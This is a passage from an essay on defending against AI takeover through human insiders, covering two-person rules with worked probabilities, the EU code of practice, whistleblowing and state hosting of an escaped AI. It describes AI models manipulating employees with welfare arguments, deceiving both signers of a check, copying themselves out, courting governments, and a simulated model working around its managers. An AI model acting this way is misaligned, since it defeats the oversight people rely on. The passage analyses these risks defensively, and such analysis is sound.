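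An engineer who fears that a model is suffering needs a reason to believe that her company takes the possibility seriously. Anthropic has promised to store its old models, which is cheap, and an outside auditor could confirm that it had done so. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that an AI could use arguments about its welfare dishonestly to win over an employee who sincerely believes she is doing right. If the company has a welfare officer, she can take the argument to him instead of judging it alone. Suleyman's objection to teaching models that their welfare matters doesn't apply to this arrangement, which doesn't change how the model is trained.

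### Insiders, and the arithmetic of two keys

A committed ally of the AI can't be talked out of helping it, so the defence is to make sure they can't do anything useful for it. The most detailed public standard is the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published for developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code calls for background checks on people who could reach the parameters of unreleased models, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and periodic tests of employees' integrity.

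Background checks are better at finding debts and criminal records than at identifying beliefs. A company could ask applicants whether they want AI to replace humanity, but an applicant who planned to betray the company would lie, and one who honestly said yes might only hold that view as a philosophical position. Limiting what any employee can do alone avoids this problem. The code's measures therefore also include limiting how many people have direct access and reviewing who has it at least every six months.

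Suppose 5,000 people have sensitive access, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to misuse it. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. Cutting the number of people with access to 50 would reduce that chance to about 5%.

Now suppose the company keeps all 5,000 but divides them into 2,500 fixed pairs, and every sensitive act needs both members of a pair. The chance that both members of a particular pair are willing is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of the 2,500 pairs has two willing members is about 0.25%.

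The pairs have to be fixed. The chance that at least two of the 5,000 employees are willing is about 96%, and if any two employees could act together, those two would only have to find each other. An AI that talks to everyone could introduce them. Changing the pairs at random every week would stop partners from becoming too close, but over two years it would raise the chance that two willing people are partners at some point to about 20%.

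The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that someone with a willing partner is no more likely than anyone else to be willing. This assumption would fail if partners were friends, if both thought AI should succeed humanity, or if an AI tried to win over both. If the AI had a 10% chance of winning over the other member of a fixed pair whenever one was willing, the chance that some pair would act would rise from 0.25% to about 39%.

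| Who can carry out the act | Chance that someone is able and willing |
|---|---|
| Any one of 5,000 people | 99.3% |
| Any two of them who find each other | 96% |
| Both members of a fixed pair, independently | 0.25% |
| A fixed pair, if the AI has a 10% chance of winning over the second member | 39% |
| A fixed pair, if that chance is 50% | 92% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a second signature protects much better when the second person forms an independent opinion. An AI could also get both signatures without a willing traitor. If both people ask the same AI whether a copy is a routine backup, one lie could deceive them both. The second person should therefore check with a source that the AI doesn't control. Even then, the rule slows down work, and people who sign hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

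Companies can't use any of these measures against a foreign government that decides to shelter an escaped AI. States would instead have to agree in advance not to host one, and to share what they know if one contacts them. Each government would be tempted to break the agreement, because an AI's help is most valuable to a country whose rivals have refused it. In the scenario where Agent-4 writes to several dozen leaders, America tries to remove this temptation by offering them a safer AI as well as threatening sanctions. An agreement would also need some way to detect hidden data centres, because otherwise a government could sign it and host the AI anyway.

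### Defences that also work against human usurpers

Many of these measures would also make it harder for a person to seize power with AI. A two-person rule blocks both a chief executive who wants to make a model secretly loyal to himself and an employee whom a misaligned AI has persuaded to tamper with its successor. Testing models for hidden goals can uncover either plot. Clear rules about what AI may do in the army give generals and AIs less room to exceed their authority.

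Each danger can also make the other more likely. A misaligned AI could offer ambitious people help against their rivals and gain influence with every bargain, as Cortés did in Mexico. Someone planning a coup might train a model to hide its loyalties from auditors, put it into military systems without proper tests, and follow its plans without fully understanding them. All of this would help a misaligned AI. Institutions that stop people from grabbing power therefore also deprive a misaligned AI of some of its most useful potential allies.

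The overlap isn't complete, because some defences against AI takeover can make it easier for humans to seize power. If a government merged all advanced AI development into one project, it might reduce the pressure to race and make security easier, but whoever ran the project would have enormous power. An AI that always obeys its managers is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is also ideal for a manager who wants to seize power. An AI that refuses illegal orders would be safer in both respects. An AI might also stop a coup by going further and working around managers it thinks are doing wrong, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the simulation with the junior employee, but people would find it hard to tell such an AI from a misaligned one.

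### Secrecy, whistleblowing and other conflicts

Strict secrecy makes it harder for insiders to leak a model, but also harder for them to warn anyone about it. The European Commission's code tries to balance these effects by letting companies remove sensitive details from the safety reports they publish, while requiring them to give the EU's AI Office full versions, except where national security law forbids it. The code also lists not retaliating against people who report serious risks to the authorities as one sign of a healthy company.

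This compromise works only if the authorities act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the California office receiving companies' incident reports has no clear power to make those companies change anything. SB 53's protections cover reports to managers and public authorities, so they wouldn't help someone who went to the press, as Peter Buxtun did about the Tuskegee experiment. A company could reasonably distinguish between sharing evidence of a danger, such as giving a regulator a memo, and publishing a model's parameters. An employee who publishes them may release a dangerous AI, whatever it told her about the public interest.

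Another conflict is that background checks can make coercion easier. A file that lists employees' debts and affairs contains what a blackmailer needs, so a company that collects one should keep it off any system its AI can read. Monitoring conversations has the same drawback, and staff who know that the company reads everything may hesitate to report a threat.

### If the AI needs nobody

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI needs people only until it can improve itself. Checks on hiring platforms and a blackmail hotline would make no difference, because it wouldn't be hiring or blackmailing anyone. Limits on delegation might delay it by keeping weapons and factories out of its reach at first. Otherwise, safety would depend on whether developers had given it acceptable goals, whether their security could contain it, and whether they chose to build it at all.

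Some security measures matter under both assumptions. The European Commission's code counts AI models as possible insider threats, and asks companies to run them in isolated environments and check training data for tampering. If a model copies itself out of the company, the company must tell the authorities within five days of learning that the model was involved. That might be soon enough if the AI still had to find a warehouse and someone to plug in its servers, but it would be too late if the AI could complete a takeover in two days.

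The decision to build such an AI is also the last point at which people can certainly stop it. Even here, the developers could unwittingly help it by relying on its own account of its goals or on safety research it helped to produce. Before training a system that doesn't need human help, they would need evidence from sources the AI had no chance to influence.
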